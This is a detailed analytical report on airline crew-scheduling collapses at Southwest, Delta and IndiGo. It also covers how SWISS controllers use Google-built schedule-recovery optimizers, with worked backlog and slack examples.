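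Over that weekend, crew schedulers told dispatch they could not take any more inquiries. Southwest no longer knew where some of its crews were. The team that booked crew hotels fell behind too, and pilots and flight attendants competed with stranded passengers for rooms. A crew without a room could not rest, so schedulers had to find another crew for its next flight. The union estimates that more than 1,000 pilots had duty days longer than 15 hours during the collapse. At least 350 others finished their assignments away from their home base and had to find their own way back.

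Southwest also began flying empty aircraft to reunite crews and planes. The union counts 517 such flights over the whole event, many of them on routes where the airline had cancelled passenger flights.

On Monday 26 December, Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. That night Watterson explained the decision to employees in a message that KENS 5 published. He wrote that the airline had aircraft and crews with legal hours left, but that its technology could not match them. According to Murray, he also wrote that schedulers were working out crew routes with pencil and paper.

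From Tuesday to Thursday, Southwest flew about a third of its schedule while it moved crews and aircraft back into position. Between 1,000 and more than 2,500 pilots were deadheading each day. Over those three days, Southwest cancelled 7,566 flights to, from or within the United States, and all other airlines together cancelled 1,077, according to tracking data cited in a letter to Jordan from thirteen members of the U.S. Senate (2023). Southwest returned to a full schedule on Friday 30 December.

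### Why each solution came too late

A solution can arrive too late because the program is slow or because its data are old. *RecovAir* (2025), a study that simulates the first day of the crisis, attributes the delay to slow computation because SkySolver could not finish before its inputs changed. Watterson gives more weight to old data. He says the software kept running, but schedulers could not record changes to individual crews' assignments in time, and without up-to-date records the software could not reassign anyone. A faster program would still produce an unusable plan if the records were wrong. The repair Southwest made afterwards fits Watterson's explanation better.

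For example, suppose a crew is due to fly from Denver to Phoenix at 1 p.m. and on to San Diego at 5 p.m. At 12:30 Southwest cancels the flight to Phoenix, and by 2 p.m. nobody has updated the crew's record. The software still shows a crew for the San Diego flight, but they are in Denver, 600 miles from Phoenix. They could fly another flight from Denver, but the software cannot offer them for it.

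Cranky Flier's *We Really Messed Up Here*, written after an interview with Jordan, describes a further weakness in SkySolver. It could find crews for future flights but could not handle an unsolved problem in the past. After 1 p.m., the break in the Denver crew's sequence was such a problem, so a scheduler had to find the crew, check their remaining hours and rebuild their assignments by hand.

Simple arithmetic shows why late cancellations did so much more damage than early ones. Suppose that *a* changes an hour reach the crew schedulers, who can record *r* an hour and deal with them in order. If *a* is greater than *r*, then after *t* hours the backlog is (*a* − *r*)*t*, and a new change waits

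(*a* − *r*)*t* / *r* hours

before anyone enters it. Let *a* be 80 and *r* be 60. After six hours, 120 changes are waiting, and a new one takes two hours to reach the records. From then on, if the airline cancels a flight less than two hours before departure, the departure time passes before the record changes, and SkySolver can no longer repair the problem. If the airline cancels a day ahead, the schedulers can work for 72 hours at the same rates before this happens.

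In practice, the rates would change. Outdated records lead to assignments that nobody can fly, which cause more late cancellations, so *a* rises. Crews phone to ask what to do, and staff have to solve by hand the problems that the software would normally solve, so *r* falls. Watterson said in an interview that there was not enough time in the day to work through the manual solutions, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

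### What the crews knew

The crews knew their own locations, but the records lacked them. IBJ reports that the scheduling system relied on crew members to report their location manually. During the collapse, they could hardly get through. Some pilots and flight attendants posted screenshots showing hold times of eight hours or more. KION reports that schedulers were also checking by hand who could still fly under the federal limits on working hours. As a result, crews who could have been working were waiting in the phone queue.

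Some dispatchers bypassed the phones by messaging crews directly. KSL's *Southwest explains its meltdown to Congress* describes a message to a cockpit computer in which a dispatcher asked the crew to confirm who was operating the flight and to send their employee numbers. "It's a mess down here," the dispatcher added. Each such exchange could restore one missing record. But according to another cockpit message, the schedulers were so far behind that dispatchers were not allowed to walk over and talk to them, so information that a crew gave a dispatcher might not reach the schedulers.

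Southwest's own procedures made the phone queue longer. The airline could notify crews of new assignments automatically, but crews could not acknowledge them electronically. Jordan told Cranky Flier in January that he believed allowing this would require a change to the union contracts. In March the company announced that it would improve the tool to allow electronic acknowledgement. Cranky Flier could not tell whether the obstacle had been the contracts or the software. If it was the contracts, part of the bottleneck was a rule the unions had agreed to.

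It is more puzzling that, according to Murray, Southwest could not even assign some deadheading pilots to work the flights they were travelling on. He says that doing so would have saved flights from cancellation. One pilot spent five days only deadheading before the airline left him in Phoenix, 1,000 miles from his base. The pilots knew which aircraft they were on, but to use them, a scheduler also had to establish that they had enough hours left, find the rest of the crew and change the record. Murray does not say which of these steps failed, or how many flights Southwest could have saved this way. His figures show that the airline had plenty of pilots who were at work but not flying.

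### Cancelling the flights without crews

Southwest had to choose which flights to cut on 26 December. Murray says it cancelled anything it considered "un-crewed" instead of having dispatch check which crews were available, though very few of the cancelled flights lacked an assigned captain and first officer. The cancellations broke up the assignments of crews who were due to work on the same aircraft later. These crews then had to deadhead more, which took seats from passengers.

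The same testimony weakens that last point. It describes crew lists that were wrong because the scheduling systems had misassigned people or lost track of them. The lists therefore could not reliably show whether a flight had a pilot at the airport. Someone would have had to call the crews to find out, and the phone lines were already full.

Watterson defends the cut as the best way to get crews and aircraft back into position, and the return to a full schedule on 30 December supports him. Suppose the cut reduces new changes from 80 an hour to 20 in the example above. The schedulers can still record 60 an hour, so they would clear a backlog of 200 in five hours. They would not need to know which flights had crews, because nearly any large cut would reduce the number of new changes.

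So the cut may have been right even if the list was poor. A better list might have let Southwest keep more flights or recover sooner, but neither side says how many of the cancelled flights had a complete crew standing by. The cut also came late. If *a* exceeds *r*, the backlog grows every hour, so a smaller cut on the 23rd or 24th might have had the same effect.

### Weather or technology?

Jordan maintains that the weather first disrupted crews and aircraft, then pushed the technology to a point where it could not help, "but it wasn't a technology event" (Axios, *Southwest Airlines CEO Bob Jordan on rebuilding reputation*, 2023). At the hearing, Watterson likewise named poor preparation for winter as the root cause, and said Southwest needed more de-icing trucks and better protection for its ground equipment (U.S. Senate Commerce Committee transcript, 2023). Murray also lists inadequate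 preparation, but alongside outdated crew technology and years of ignored warnings.

They agree on much of the sequence, and the dates help resolve where they differ. By Watterson's own account, the near-total shutdowns at Denver and Midway were over by the end of 23 December. The 7,566 cancellations in the senators' letter, about 45 percent of the union's total, came from the 27th to the 29th. Southwest made most of them deliberately, to find and reposition its crews. The weather started the disruption but does not explain why Southwest was still cancelling most of its flights when other airlines had nearly stopped.

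Murray says that other airlines used the same GE software during the storm without trouble. This counts against the simplest technical explanation, that SkySolver was a bad product, and against blaming the weather alone. The comparison is imperfect, because the other airlines had different networks and may have made fewer late cancellations, so their software may never have had to process such a backlog. It still suggests that the same optimizer can work or fail depending on the records it receives and how many changes people have to enter.

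Managers also planned their early cancellations for milder weather than they got, so they had to cancel more flights late. People on the ground had informal knowledge about engine covers and de-icing, but experienced people in the control center were among those who thought the plan would hold.

In its review with the consultancy Oliver Wyman, Southwest Airlines (2023) also gives a mixed explanation, citing the severity of the storm and the volume of late cancellations, which overwhelmed the stations, the crew network and the internal tools. According to CIO Dive, the reviewers interviewed union representatives and employees in technology, crew scheduling and the control center. However, the review is not fully independent, because the company chose the consultancy. By mid-2023, executives were openly calling the episode a systemic failure, according to The Points Guy.

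The U.S. Department of Transportation imposed a $140 million penalty on Southwest for its overwhelmed call center, late flight notifications and slow refunds, but made no finding on why the crew system broke down. It also closed an inquiry into whether Southwest had scheduled more flights than it could operate, again without a finding. The airline agreed to the penalty but denied breaking the law.

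### How judgment lost

During Southwest's collapse, people's judgment had too little effect mainly because they could not get what they knew into the tool in time, rather than because they were overruled by a supervisor or swayed by a proposal. Crews knew where they were, and pilots in passenger seats knew which aircraft they were on, but this information could reach the records only through schedulers, who were already hours behind.

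More authority to override the software would not have helped, because a scheduler who rejected a SkySolver assignment would still have had to find another crew by telephone. Murray and Watterson do not describe schedulers who trusted a bad proposal against their better judgment. By the worst days, the schedulers were doing much of the work without the tool.

Before the storm, though, managers had overruled or set aside the union's advice. The union says it had warned since 2014 that the crew scheduling process was failing. In a November 2022 podcast, Murray said a single thunderstorm or router failure could cause a complete meltdown. At the hearing, Watterson confirmed that executives had received such warnings and said the airline had acted on some of them, according to KERA News' *'You were warned'* (2023). By the union's count, Southwest had suffered a major failure every 18 months on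 average since 2011, so another was easy to predict. The union's diagnosis that crew scheduling was failing was more valuable than its prediction. It had also traced an earlier failure to crew scheduling, in October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations and a loss of $75 million.

### A simulation of 22 December

*RecovAir*, from the University of California San Diego and the University of Michigan, tests how well simple recovery rules would have worked on the first day. The simulation moves aircraft, crews and passengers through Southwest's network and limits each airport to roughly its actual number of departures and arrivals. Southwest's crew schedules are private, so the researchers calculated the minimum number of crews each airport would need and doubled it.

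When a flight lacks an aircraft or crew, one rule assigns whichever one at the airport will be free soonest. If there is none, the search is repeated ten minutes later. With this rule, the simulated airline had 15.9 percent more cancellations and 12.8 percent more minutes of delay than Southwest actually had. Another rule looks for chains of up to five uncovered flights that a spare aircraft could fly. With that rule, the simulated airline had 5.8 percent less delay than Southwest actually had, but 28.8 percent more cancellations.

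These crude rules came close to the airline's own result, but the researchers warn against using this as support for them. The public flight data show which aircraft each flight ended up with after all the changes, and leave out international and empty flights. On a calm day in 2024, the first rule produced more than twice the real delay, which the researchers attribute to these gaps in the data.

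The simulation also leaves out the loss of crew locations that later crippled Southwest's operation. Every simulated crew has a known location, and the airline did not lose track of its crews on a large scale until after 22 December. Reproducing the later days would require adding a delay between a change in a crew's position and the update to the recovery rule's data. *RecovAir* would suit such a test because it applies a rule repeatedly as the day unfolds, while most studies give an optimizer one fixed picture of a disruption. It simulates nearly 4,000 flights in less than a second.

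One of the paper's figures is doubtful. It cites the pilots' union for the claim that Southwest flew about 1,500 empty flights on 22 December alone, but the union's testimony gives 517 for the whole event. The lower number is more plausible, because 1,500 would be more than a third of the flights in the simulated day.

### What Southwest changed

Southwest repaired SkySolver first. Watterson told the senators on 9 February 2023 that the fix would go live the next day, and the company had finished the upgrade by March. Cranky Flier explains that the new version can solve problems already in the past, which it must do before it can work on current ones. Without this change, the software would have become less useful the further the schedulers fell behind.

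Other changes help staff keep up with cancellations. Southwest set up a team of extra staff who can join crew recovery at the first sign of a backlog, and a dashboard that warns when the operation approaches set limits. It planned more capacity on the crew schedulers' phone lines and put network planning and the control center under one senior leader. It also promised to integrate aircraft and crew recovery more closely, and to buy de-icing trucks, engine covers and heaters, which reduce the number of late cancellations.

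The first test came in January 2023, before the software fix, when a failure of an FAA computer system stopped departures across the country for nearly two hours. Southwest cancelled more than 400 flights and delayed over half of the rest, but was working normally the next day, according to AviationPros' *Southwest Airlines CEO Bob Jordan Talks about the Holiday Meltdown* (2023). This test was much milder than December's, when two crew bases were nearly shut for more than a day.

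The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) reports that by late 2025 Southwest had spent over $112.4 million on its control center, including optimizers for aircraft and crew recovery. Between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025, Southwest rose from sixth to third among the ten largest US airlines for punctuality, and from eighth to third for the share of scheduled flights it completed. The Department attributed the improvement to the investment and waived the last $11 million of Southwest's penalty.

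The spending probably helped, but rankings can't measure how much. Southwest invested more than $1 billion across its operations, so the control center was only one of many changes, and a ranking also depends on how well other airlines do. Good averages also don't rule out another collapse. According to Watterson, Southwest had been completing 99.1 percent of its flights in the last quarter of 2022 before the storm, its best result in years.

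## Delta in 2024 and IndiGo in 2025: is Southwest's failure typical?

Southwest's recovery stalled because crew assignments changed faster than schedulers could record the changes. Delta Air Lines' recovery stalled in much the same way in July 2024, when it lost track of its crews after a faulty software update. IndiGo, India's largest airline, had a different problem in December 2025. It had planned its schedule so tightly that it did not have enough pilots once new rest rules took effect.

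### Delta loses track of its crews

On Friday 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and United about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026). The gap widened as the days passed. On Monday, Delta cancelled 1,160 flights, almost 30 percent of its schedule, while United, JetBlue and American together cancelled fewer than 200, Fortune (2024) reports.

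The crashed computers explain the first day of Delta's disruption better than the fourth. In its complaint against CrowdStrike, Delta Air Lines (2024) described machines that crashed again each time they restarted. Staff had to repair them one at a time because the update had also made remote repair impossible. Delta had to physically reset 40,000 servers, according to Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder*. But even in the complaint, Delta wrote that the delay in clearing the faulty files lasted hours, not days, for many employees.

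View from the Wing's *Delta Air Lines Meltdown* summarizes leaked remarks by Delta's chief information officer that give a similar timeline. More than 1,500 key systems went down, and most were running again within a few hours. The systems then had to exchange so much data that two of them kept failing. One managed the gates at the Atlanta hub and recovered the same day. The other tracked the crews, and Delta was still trying to fix it on Monday.

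On Sunday, Delta chief executive Ed Bastian told customers that a crew-tracking tool was "unable to effectively process the unprecedented number of changes" that followed the shutdown. A day later, the company said in *Delta people working 24/7 to restore operation, support customers* that it had enough crews, but that the system for getting them to the right place at the right time needed "the most time and manual support to synchronize".

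Synchronizing takes so long because crew changes continue while the tracker is down. Suppose the tracker stops for six hours while 80 crew changes occur each hour. It restarts 480 changes behind. If it then processes 100 an hour while 80 new ones arrive, it gains only 20 an hour and needs a full day to catch up. In the earlier Southwest example, the backlog grew because people could not keep pace. Here the system processes changes faster than they arrive, but it still assigns crews from old information for a day.

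Delta published one figure about its backlog. In *Delta teams make progress to restore operation*, a message to employees on Tuesday 23 July, Delta said that the backlog in the queue that builds crews' trips had fallen by 75 percent in 36 hours, so the queue was shrinking by about Monday morning, three days after the computer crash. Cancellations halved between Monday and Tuesday. Delta still had to move aircraft and people back into position, and didn't expect to return to normal until the end of the week.

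Microsoft, which Delta was threatening to sue along with CrowdStrike, disputes part of this account. In a letter from its lawyer, Microsoft (2024) said that the crew system ran on technology from other suppliers, such as IBM, and not on Windows. Bastian had mentioned the tool as an example of the Windows applications affected by the update. Both statements could be true if a Windows program fed data to a larger crew system that ran on something else. If Microsoft is right, Delta's failure resembles Southwest's even more closely, because the main crew system would have kept running without the current information it needed.

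### Why other airlines recovered sooner

Other large airlines also had to restart their computers. Delta said that 60 percent of its critical applications ran on Windows, including the backups, so the same update could disable both a system and its backup. Travel Weekly describes Delta's repair as a bigger job than any other airline faced.

Timing may have mattered too. Robert Isom, chief executive of American Airlines, told investors that an airline should act quickly in such an event, before it loses the ability to recover. That agrees with what happened at Southwest, where late cancellations did the most damage. But Isom was praising his own company, and if Delta's account of its repairs is right, American had fewer broken systems to deal with.

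Bastian also pointed out that it was the busiest travel weekend of the summer and that Delta's flights were more than 90 percent full, FlightGlobal reports. With so few empty seats, passengers from cancelled flights had to wait longer for another flight. But full flights do not explain why Delta could not find its crews, and competitors' flights were presumably busy that weekend too.

### What Delta's staff did by hand

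The crews again had information that the company needed. On the fifth day, the head of the Delta branch of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wrote in the *Chairman's Letter* (2024) that pilots could not contact the company "in any capacity", and that this happened in every major disruption. The union offered to send its own scheduling experts while Delta tried to restore operations "one flight at a time".

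Delta offered pilots double pay for extra trips. It also told deadheading crew members that they could work the flight they were travelling on if they were qualified and rested. Southwest had reportedly failed to arrange this for some of its pilots. It is harder than it looks. The union warned that in some circumstances a pilot who did this would break federal rest rules, and it referred members to guidance on duty days that consist only of deadheading.

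Manual recovery makes checks against these rules less reliable. The union warned pilots that some supervisors might not know the contract or the federal rules well, and told pilots to know the rules themselves. It expected a significant number of scheduling violations. People improvising can find crews that the software has lost, but they can also assign crews that working software would have ruled out.

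### Who was responsible at Delta

Delta blames CrowdStrike. It says it had not enabled automatic updates, CrowdStrike installed this one anyway, and a test on a single computer would have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike also sent the update to customers all at once instead of in stages. According to WABE's *Delta sues CrowdStrike over summer tech outage*, CrowdStrike denies causing the harm Delta claims and says Delta refused help and had failed to modernize its technology. Microsoft also says Delta failed to modernize, based on a review that Microsoft's lawyer called preliminary. Delta says it has invested billions of dollars in technology.

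These positions can be reconciled, since CrowdStrike can be responsible for the crash and Delta for some of the days of disruption that followed. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that a Georgia judge has allowed much of Delta's case to proceed. The litigation was still pending in June 2026.

The US Department of Transportation has not settled the matter either. It opened an investigation within days of the crash and closed it without a penalty in November 2025, but the decision became public only the following June, according to Shepardson (2026), *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike outage*. The department's statement covers refunds, baggage and help for passengers with disabilities, but does not explain why the crew tracker took so long to recover. Delta welcomed the closure as recognition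 of the "catastrophic circumstances" the industry faced. The disruption cost the airline about $380 million in revenue and another $170 million in expenses, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Delta files lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage that triggered meltdown*.

### IndiGo runs short of captains

IndiGo's collapse came after India tightened its rules on pilots' working hours and rest, not after a computer crash. Airlines had up to 18 months to phase in the changes, with full compliance due in November 2025, The Crossbill reports. From 3 to 5 December, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, stranding more than 300,000 passengers. Many had few alternatives because IndiGo has about 66 percent of the domestic market, according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026).

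The regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, appointed a four-member committee to find out why. According to Asianet Newsable, whose wording appears to be close to the official text, the committee named four primary causes: "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the new rules, "deficiencies in system software support", and weaknesses in how IndiGo organized its management and controlled its flights.

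The details in Firstpost suggest that "over-optimisation" describes a broader problem than a flawed optimizer. IndiGo had tried to get as much work as possible from its aircraft and crews, and had kept very little in reserve. Its rosters came close to the legal duty limits and relied heavily on deadheading, aircraft swaps and extended duty. Planners could produce such rosters with an optimizer or a spreadsheet. The committee criticized the plan IndiGo took into December, and its reported findings do not describe software that proposed a bad repair during the disruption.

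The finding about software support is harder to interpret because the published conclusions don't specify the fault. IndiGo's programs may have lacked the new rules, been unable to rebuild rosters fast enough, or shown planners outdated information. The Wire reports that a parliamentary panel found the replies of both IndiGo and the regulator "evasive", so some of the omissions may be deliberate.

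The shortage of pilots is clearer. After the crisis, the regulator found that IndiGo had 65 fewer captains than it needed to comply with the new rules, according to Scroll's *DGCA fines IndiGo Rs 22.2 crore for December flight disruptions*. If each missing captain would have flown four flights a day, the shortage directly explains 780 cancellations over three days, less than a third of the total. The shortage may have been larger in early December. Knock-on effects probably explain much of the rest. For example, cancelling a flight that is carrying another crew to its next assignment can leave a second flight without a crew.

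### How an efficient plan removes slack

Slack is the time, people and aircraft that a plan would not need if everything went right. A planner who minimizes the cost of the schedule as written will tend to remove slack, because that cost includes a reserve captain's salary but doesn't account for the flight the captain might keep from being cancelled in December.

In an invented example, an airline must cover 1,900 hours of crew duty a day, and no crew may work more than ten hours. It can roster each crew for 9.5 hours or 8.5. If delays would push a crew past the limit, a relief crew must take over its last flight.

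| | 9.5-hour duties | 8.5-hour duties |
|---|---|---|
| Crews on the roster | 200 | 224 |
| Delay a crew can absorb | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Crews delayed longer than that | 20% | 4% |
| Relief crews needed on average | 40 | 9 |
| Total crews needed | 240 | 233 |

An optimizer that counts only the crews on the roster chooses the longer duties because they need 24 fewer crews. Once relief crews are included, the shorter duties need seven fewer. If only 10 percent of crews ran more than 30 minutes late, the longer duties would need 220 crews, including relief, and would be the better plan. A tight schedule can therefore be the right choice for an airline that usually runs on time. But average delays understate the risk, because a storm delays many crews on the same day. If half of the 200 crews ran more than 30 minutes late, the airline would need 100 relief crews.

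Now suppose a new rule lowers the duty limit to nine hours. All 200 crews on the longer duties would exceed it even if every flight were on time. Even with every duty at exactly nine hours, that airline would need 212 crews, and it has 200. The airline with 8.5-hour duties could keep its roster, with 30 minutes to spare on each duty. This resembles what the committee found at IndiGo, where the rosters had little margin and managers had not prepared for the new rule that removed it.

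An airline can add a penalty for plans with little slack to the optimizer's cost function, so that removing slack adds to a plan's cost. Someone still has to set the size of the penalty by deciding how much the airline should spend each day to protect against a bad week.

### Warnings, penalties and IndiGo's defense

IndiGo could have foreseen the shortage months earlier by comparing the rules, its winter schedule and its number of captains. It already had this information, so it didn't need a mechanic's judgment or a call to a distant airport. The reported findings don't show whether anyone in crew planning made this comparison and warned management. At Southwest, by contrast, the pilots' union had warned executives for years.

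The regulator held people at several levels responsible. It cautioned the chief executive for inadequate oversight and warned the chief operating officer for failing to assess the effects of the winter schedule and the new rules, Deccan Herald reports. It also warned the head of the operations control center and ordered IndiGo to remove him from his current duties. According to The Pioneer's *IndiGo fined INR 22.2 cr for December chaos*, the regulator also warned managers of flight operations and crew planning for lapses in staffing and rosters.

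IndiGo's fine was 222 million rupees, made up of 18 million for violations of aviation requirements and 3 million a day for 68 days (News On AIR, 2026). The airline also had to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, tied to reforms. The aviation consultant Mark Martin put the fine at about $2.2 million and said IndiGo had got off easily, according to Outlook Business. The chief executive, Pieter Elbers, has since left.

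In a separate competition case, IndiGo called the disruption "a one-off event" that arose from unfortunate and "partially unforeseen" circumstances, and said the aviation regulator had reached the same conclusion (Competition Commission of India, *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with Business Today (2026), which reports that the committee blamed systemic failures in planning, oversight and operational control rather than external shocks alone. IndiGo's co-founder Rahul Bhatia has said that the rest rules may make Indian airlines less competitive. He may be right, but the airline still had time to prepare for them.

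To settle the competition case, IndiGo has offered to improve how it handles large disruptions and looks after passengers. A crisis group would meet online within 15 minutes and in person within an hour, according to IANS's *CCI seeks public comments on IndiGo offer in abuse of market dominance case* (2026). Such a group could cancel flights earlier and more sensibly, but it could not fix a shortage of 65 captains.

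### Separating the causes

The three collapses looked alike to passengers because each airline ended up with crews and aircraft in the wrong places, but they had different causes.

| Cause | Southwest, 2022 | Delta, 2024 | IndiGo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost information about the current state | Schedulers could not record changes in time | The crew tracker could not catch up after the crash | Not among the reported findings |
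| Too little slack in the plan | Crews were available, but too few schedulers | Crews were available, but few empty seats | Few reserves, and too few captains for the new rules |
| A bad proposal from an optimizer | One recovery plan did not match the available crews | None reported | None reported; the software faults are unspecified |
| Management's choices | Late cancellations, poor winter preparation, years of warnings | Backups that depended on the same operating system | Rosters near the limits despite notice of the new rules |

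A remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. A better crew tracker would have shown IndiGo that it had too few captains, but would not have supplied more. Delta could not locate the crews it already had, so it would have had the same trouble with extra captains. The causes can also make each other worse, because in a schedule without slack each delay forces more changes, which makes it harder to keep crew records up to date.

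Neither the Delta nor the IndiGo collapse is a documented case of an optimizer's plan overriding a person's better judgment. Delta's statements, its complaint and the union's letter describe missing information and unanswered calls, but no scheduler who had to carry out a proposal they thought was wrong. The Indian committee criticized managers for what they tried to maximize, so if software built IndiGo's rosters, it may have done exactly what the managers wanted.

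This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because lawyers and regulators investigate who broke a contract or a rule. They have little reason to examine why a tired scheduler accepted one proposal out of hundreds.

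## SWISS and Alaska Airlines: how often people take a tool's advice

Two other airlines have published figures on how staff treat a tool's proposals when the tool is working normally. At SWISS, 26 percent of the changes that operations controllers made over three years came from software proposals. At Alaska Airlines, dispatchers accepted 32 percent of a tool's proposals for better routes during a trial in 2020. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of the changes made and the second is a share of the tool's proposals.

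### How the SWISS system builds a plan

Lufthansa Group, which owns SWISS, began working with Google on schedule repair in 2019. *The beauty of complexity*, a Lufthansa presentation by Christian Most, cites as background more than 5,000 cancelled flights between April and September 2018, and millions of complaints. Lufthansa wanted software that would suggest options to its staff and work on top of its existing systems.

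Davies et al., who work at Google, SWISS and Lufthansa, describe a system with two main programs. The IrrOptimizer, named after the industry term "irregular operations", repairs the schedule after a disruption. The Schedule Optimizer improves the plan for the following hours and days by reassigning aircraft and crews, but it cannot delay or cancel flights.

The IrrOptimizer divides the repair among an aircraft solver, a passenger solver and a crew solver, matching the three departments in the SWISS control center. All three work from a shared list of possible versions of each flight. One version might leave on time with a small aircraft, and another 20 minutes late with a larger one. Each solver returns a plan for its own part of the problem, with a cost. A coordinating program then picks one plan from each solver so as to

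minimize cost of aircraft plan + cost of passenger plan + cost of crew plan,

on condition that all three plans use the same version of every flight.

When the plans conflict, the coordinating program changes the price it attaches to each version and runs the solvers again. Suppose many passengers are connecting to a flight. Leaving on time would cost 10,000 in missed connections, leaving 20 minutes late would cost 6,000, and leaving 40 minutes late would cost 4,000. But after a 40-minute delay, the crew would run out of legal hours. The coordinating program raises the price of the 40-minute version until the passenger solver returns a plan with the 20-minute version, which the crew can fly. A real disruption involves too many combinations to check, so the program almost always stops at a time limit and returns the best plan it has found.

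The passenger solver accounts for details that a standard charge per missed connection would omit. It allows extra time for passengers whose passports put them in a longer immigration queue, and it considers frequent flyers' access to priority security lanes. It can also assign one of the few vehicles that take passengers straight to their next gate. The cost of disrupting a journey includes the compensation the airline owes and an estimate of the future bookings it will lose. The project team set these costs by hand in consultation with operations controllers, so the tool's proposals already reflect some of the controllers' judgment. Passenger costs make up most of the total, so a mistake in setting them could distort many plans.

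Crew rules fill several books and differ between airlines, and even between groups of staff at one airline. The solver contains only the most basic rules. Each airline writes the rest as a small program and sends it with every request, so the airline can change a rule without waiting for Google to rebuild the solver. The crew solver typically adds a small penalty for every change to a crew's assignments, because crews dislike changes and a controller has to review each one and put it into effect.

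### Slack and bad data

If the Schedule Optimizer minimized only operating costs, it would fill the schedules of the most fuel-efficient aircraft and leave them almost no slack. Davies et al. prevent this with a penalty based on how long an aircraft waits between two flights. The penalty favors a few spare minutes, which absorb a small delay, or a gap long enough for extra flights. It discourages gaps of one or two hours, which are longer than a small delay requires but too short for the aircraft to replace one that breaks down.

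For example, suppose two aircraft have three spare hours between them. If each has 90 minutes, neither can take over a round trip that needs two and a half hours. If one has 10 minutes and the other has 170, the second can serve as a reserve for that trip. Davies et al. did not measure how much these penalties helped, because many other things affect how well an airline copes with a disruption. They relied mainly on feedback from users.

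Another design choice helps controllers find errors in the data. The IrrOptimizer may cancel any flight that has not yet left, although cancelling usually costs a great deal. It can therefore always return a plan, even if it has to cancel every remaining flight. Suppose the database shows an aircraft in maintenance until 2 p.m., but the mechanics have finished early and the aircraft is due to leave at 1 p.m. No other aircraft is available. If the solver had to operate every flight, it would find no valid plan and return nothing, even for the rest of the network. Instead, it cancels the 1 p.m. flight and plans the others. A controller who knows that the aircraft is ready can see from the odd cancellation that the maintenance record is wrong, and correct the record.

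Controllers can spot a data error from an odd cancellation only if the error makes a flight appear impossible. If the database lists one hour for a repair that will take four, the solver returns a plan with no odd cancellation, so it looks normal to the controller.

Preparing the data took far more work than the mathematics. About 20 developers spent four years on the data and on the screens where users resolve conflicts between databases, while five built the solvers. If one database shows that an aircraft took off partway through scheduled maintenance, someone has to find out whether the mechanics finished early or still have to do the work. Staff can resolve such conflicts by hand for a plan they make every few weeks, but not for one they make several times a day under time pressure. At Southwest and Delta, too, keeping the records current was harder than searching for a plan.

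### What 26 percent measures

Between January 2022 and January 2025, SWISS controllers accepted 222,714 changes that the solvers proposed. They used the Schedule Optimizer on 1,038 days and published its results as the airline's official plan 6,797 times, or six to seven times a day. This is a considerable success, given that Feigh and Pritchett had found two decades earlier that controllers at four US airlines rarely used their optimization software.

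The accepted proposals were 26 percent of all the changes that controllers made. This does not mean that controllers rejected the other 74 percent. Those changes, about 634,000 of them, were ones that the controllers devised and carried out themselves. Let *A* be the number of accepted proposals, *N* the number of all proposals, and *M* the number of changes made without the solver. Then

share of changes = *A* / (*A* + *M*), and acceptance rate = *A* / *N*.

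Davies et al. give the share but not *N*, so nobody can calculate the acceptance rate from their figures. Suppose 260 of 1,000 changes came from the solver. The share is 26 percent whether the solver proposed 260 changes and controllers accepted them all, or it proposed 2,600 and they accepted a tenth. The share can also fall without any loss of trust in the tool. If a storm forces controllers to make another 1,000 changes by hand, the share drops from 26 to 13 percent.

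It is also unclear what *N* should count. The average published plan contained about 33 accepted changes. If a controller runs the solver three times and publishes the third plan, the first two could count as two refused plans, as dozens of refused changes, or as no refusals if the controller was only trying out options.

The figures also don't show how carefully controllers checked the changes they accepted. On days when they used the solver, they accepted about 215 changes on average. Checking each for one minute would take more than three and a half hours. They may not have needed to check every change, because many are probably routine and the solver has already tested them against the rules.

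Davies et al. mention that users may alter a plan "because of factors that are as yet unknown to the system". These overrides might show what information controllers had that the solver lacked, but the paper doesn't report how many there were or why users made them.

### Where the savings came from

By January 2025, SWISS had saved 8.5 million Swiss francs in fuel, landing, parking and handling costs, or about 38 francs per accepted change. The paper's abstract gives a higher, undated total of EUR 12 million. Davies et al. attribute the 8.5 million directly to the Schedule Optimizer, so the savings come from improving later schedules rather than from live recovery. A new, recently serviced aircraft can be up to 10 percent more fuel-efficient than an older one of the same type, and the solver can assign it to the flights where this saves the most.

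Software has clear advantages at this task. Before the solver was introduced, one controller spent a full shift each day preparing the next day's aircraft assignments. Most of that time went on fixing problems, such as aircraft that would miss their maintenance, so the controller usually accepted the first reasonable plan. Controllers working by hand changed at most 20 rotations for the next day, while the solver regularly changes more than 100 over three days.

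The task also depends less on news that comes by phone. At night most aircraft are parked or on predictable long-haul flights, new disruptions are rarer, and the solver can run for hours. A controller who expects trouble with one aircraft has time to find out more before the plan takes effect.

The simpler form of the Schedule Optimizer gives up some possible savings so that controllers can use its plans. It keeps the same type of aircraft on each flight, and keeps crews with short connections on the same aircraft, so existing crew assignments remain valid. The more advanced form can change aircraft types, but it starts with plans close to the current one and gradually allows larger changes. Plans with fewer changes are also easier for controllers to carry out.

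The 8.5 million is the fall in estimated operating costs when controllers replaced an existing plan with one from the solver. A controller with more time might have found some of these savings unaided, so the figure is an upper limit on what the solver added, at least for the costs it covers. But it leaves out any benefit from the extra slack.

### The USD 200,000 comparison

Davies et al. describe one case from live recovery. Shortly before the official launch of the passenger-rerouting system, a long-haul aircraft needed unexpected maintenance. A project member who happened to be in the control center suggested comparing the solver's plan with the operations controller's. The controller had more than ten years of experience, but the solver's plan was over USD 200,000 cheaper by the system's estimate.

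The estimate came from the same cost model the solver uses. Because the solver searches for the cheapest plan under that model, it should usually do better than a person by that measure, unless its search is poor. That it did better is therefore weak evidence, though the size of the gap is more informative.

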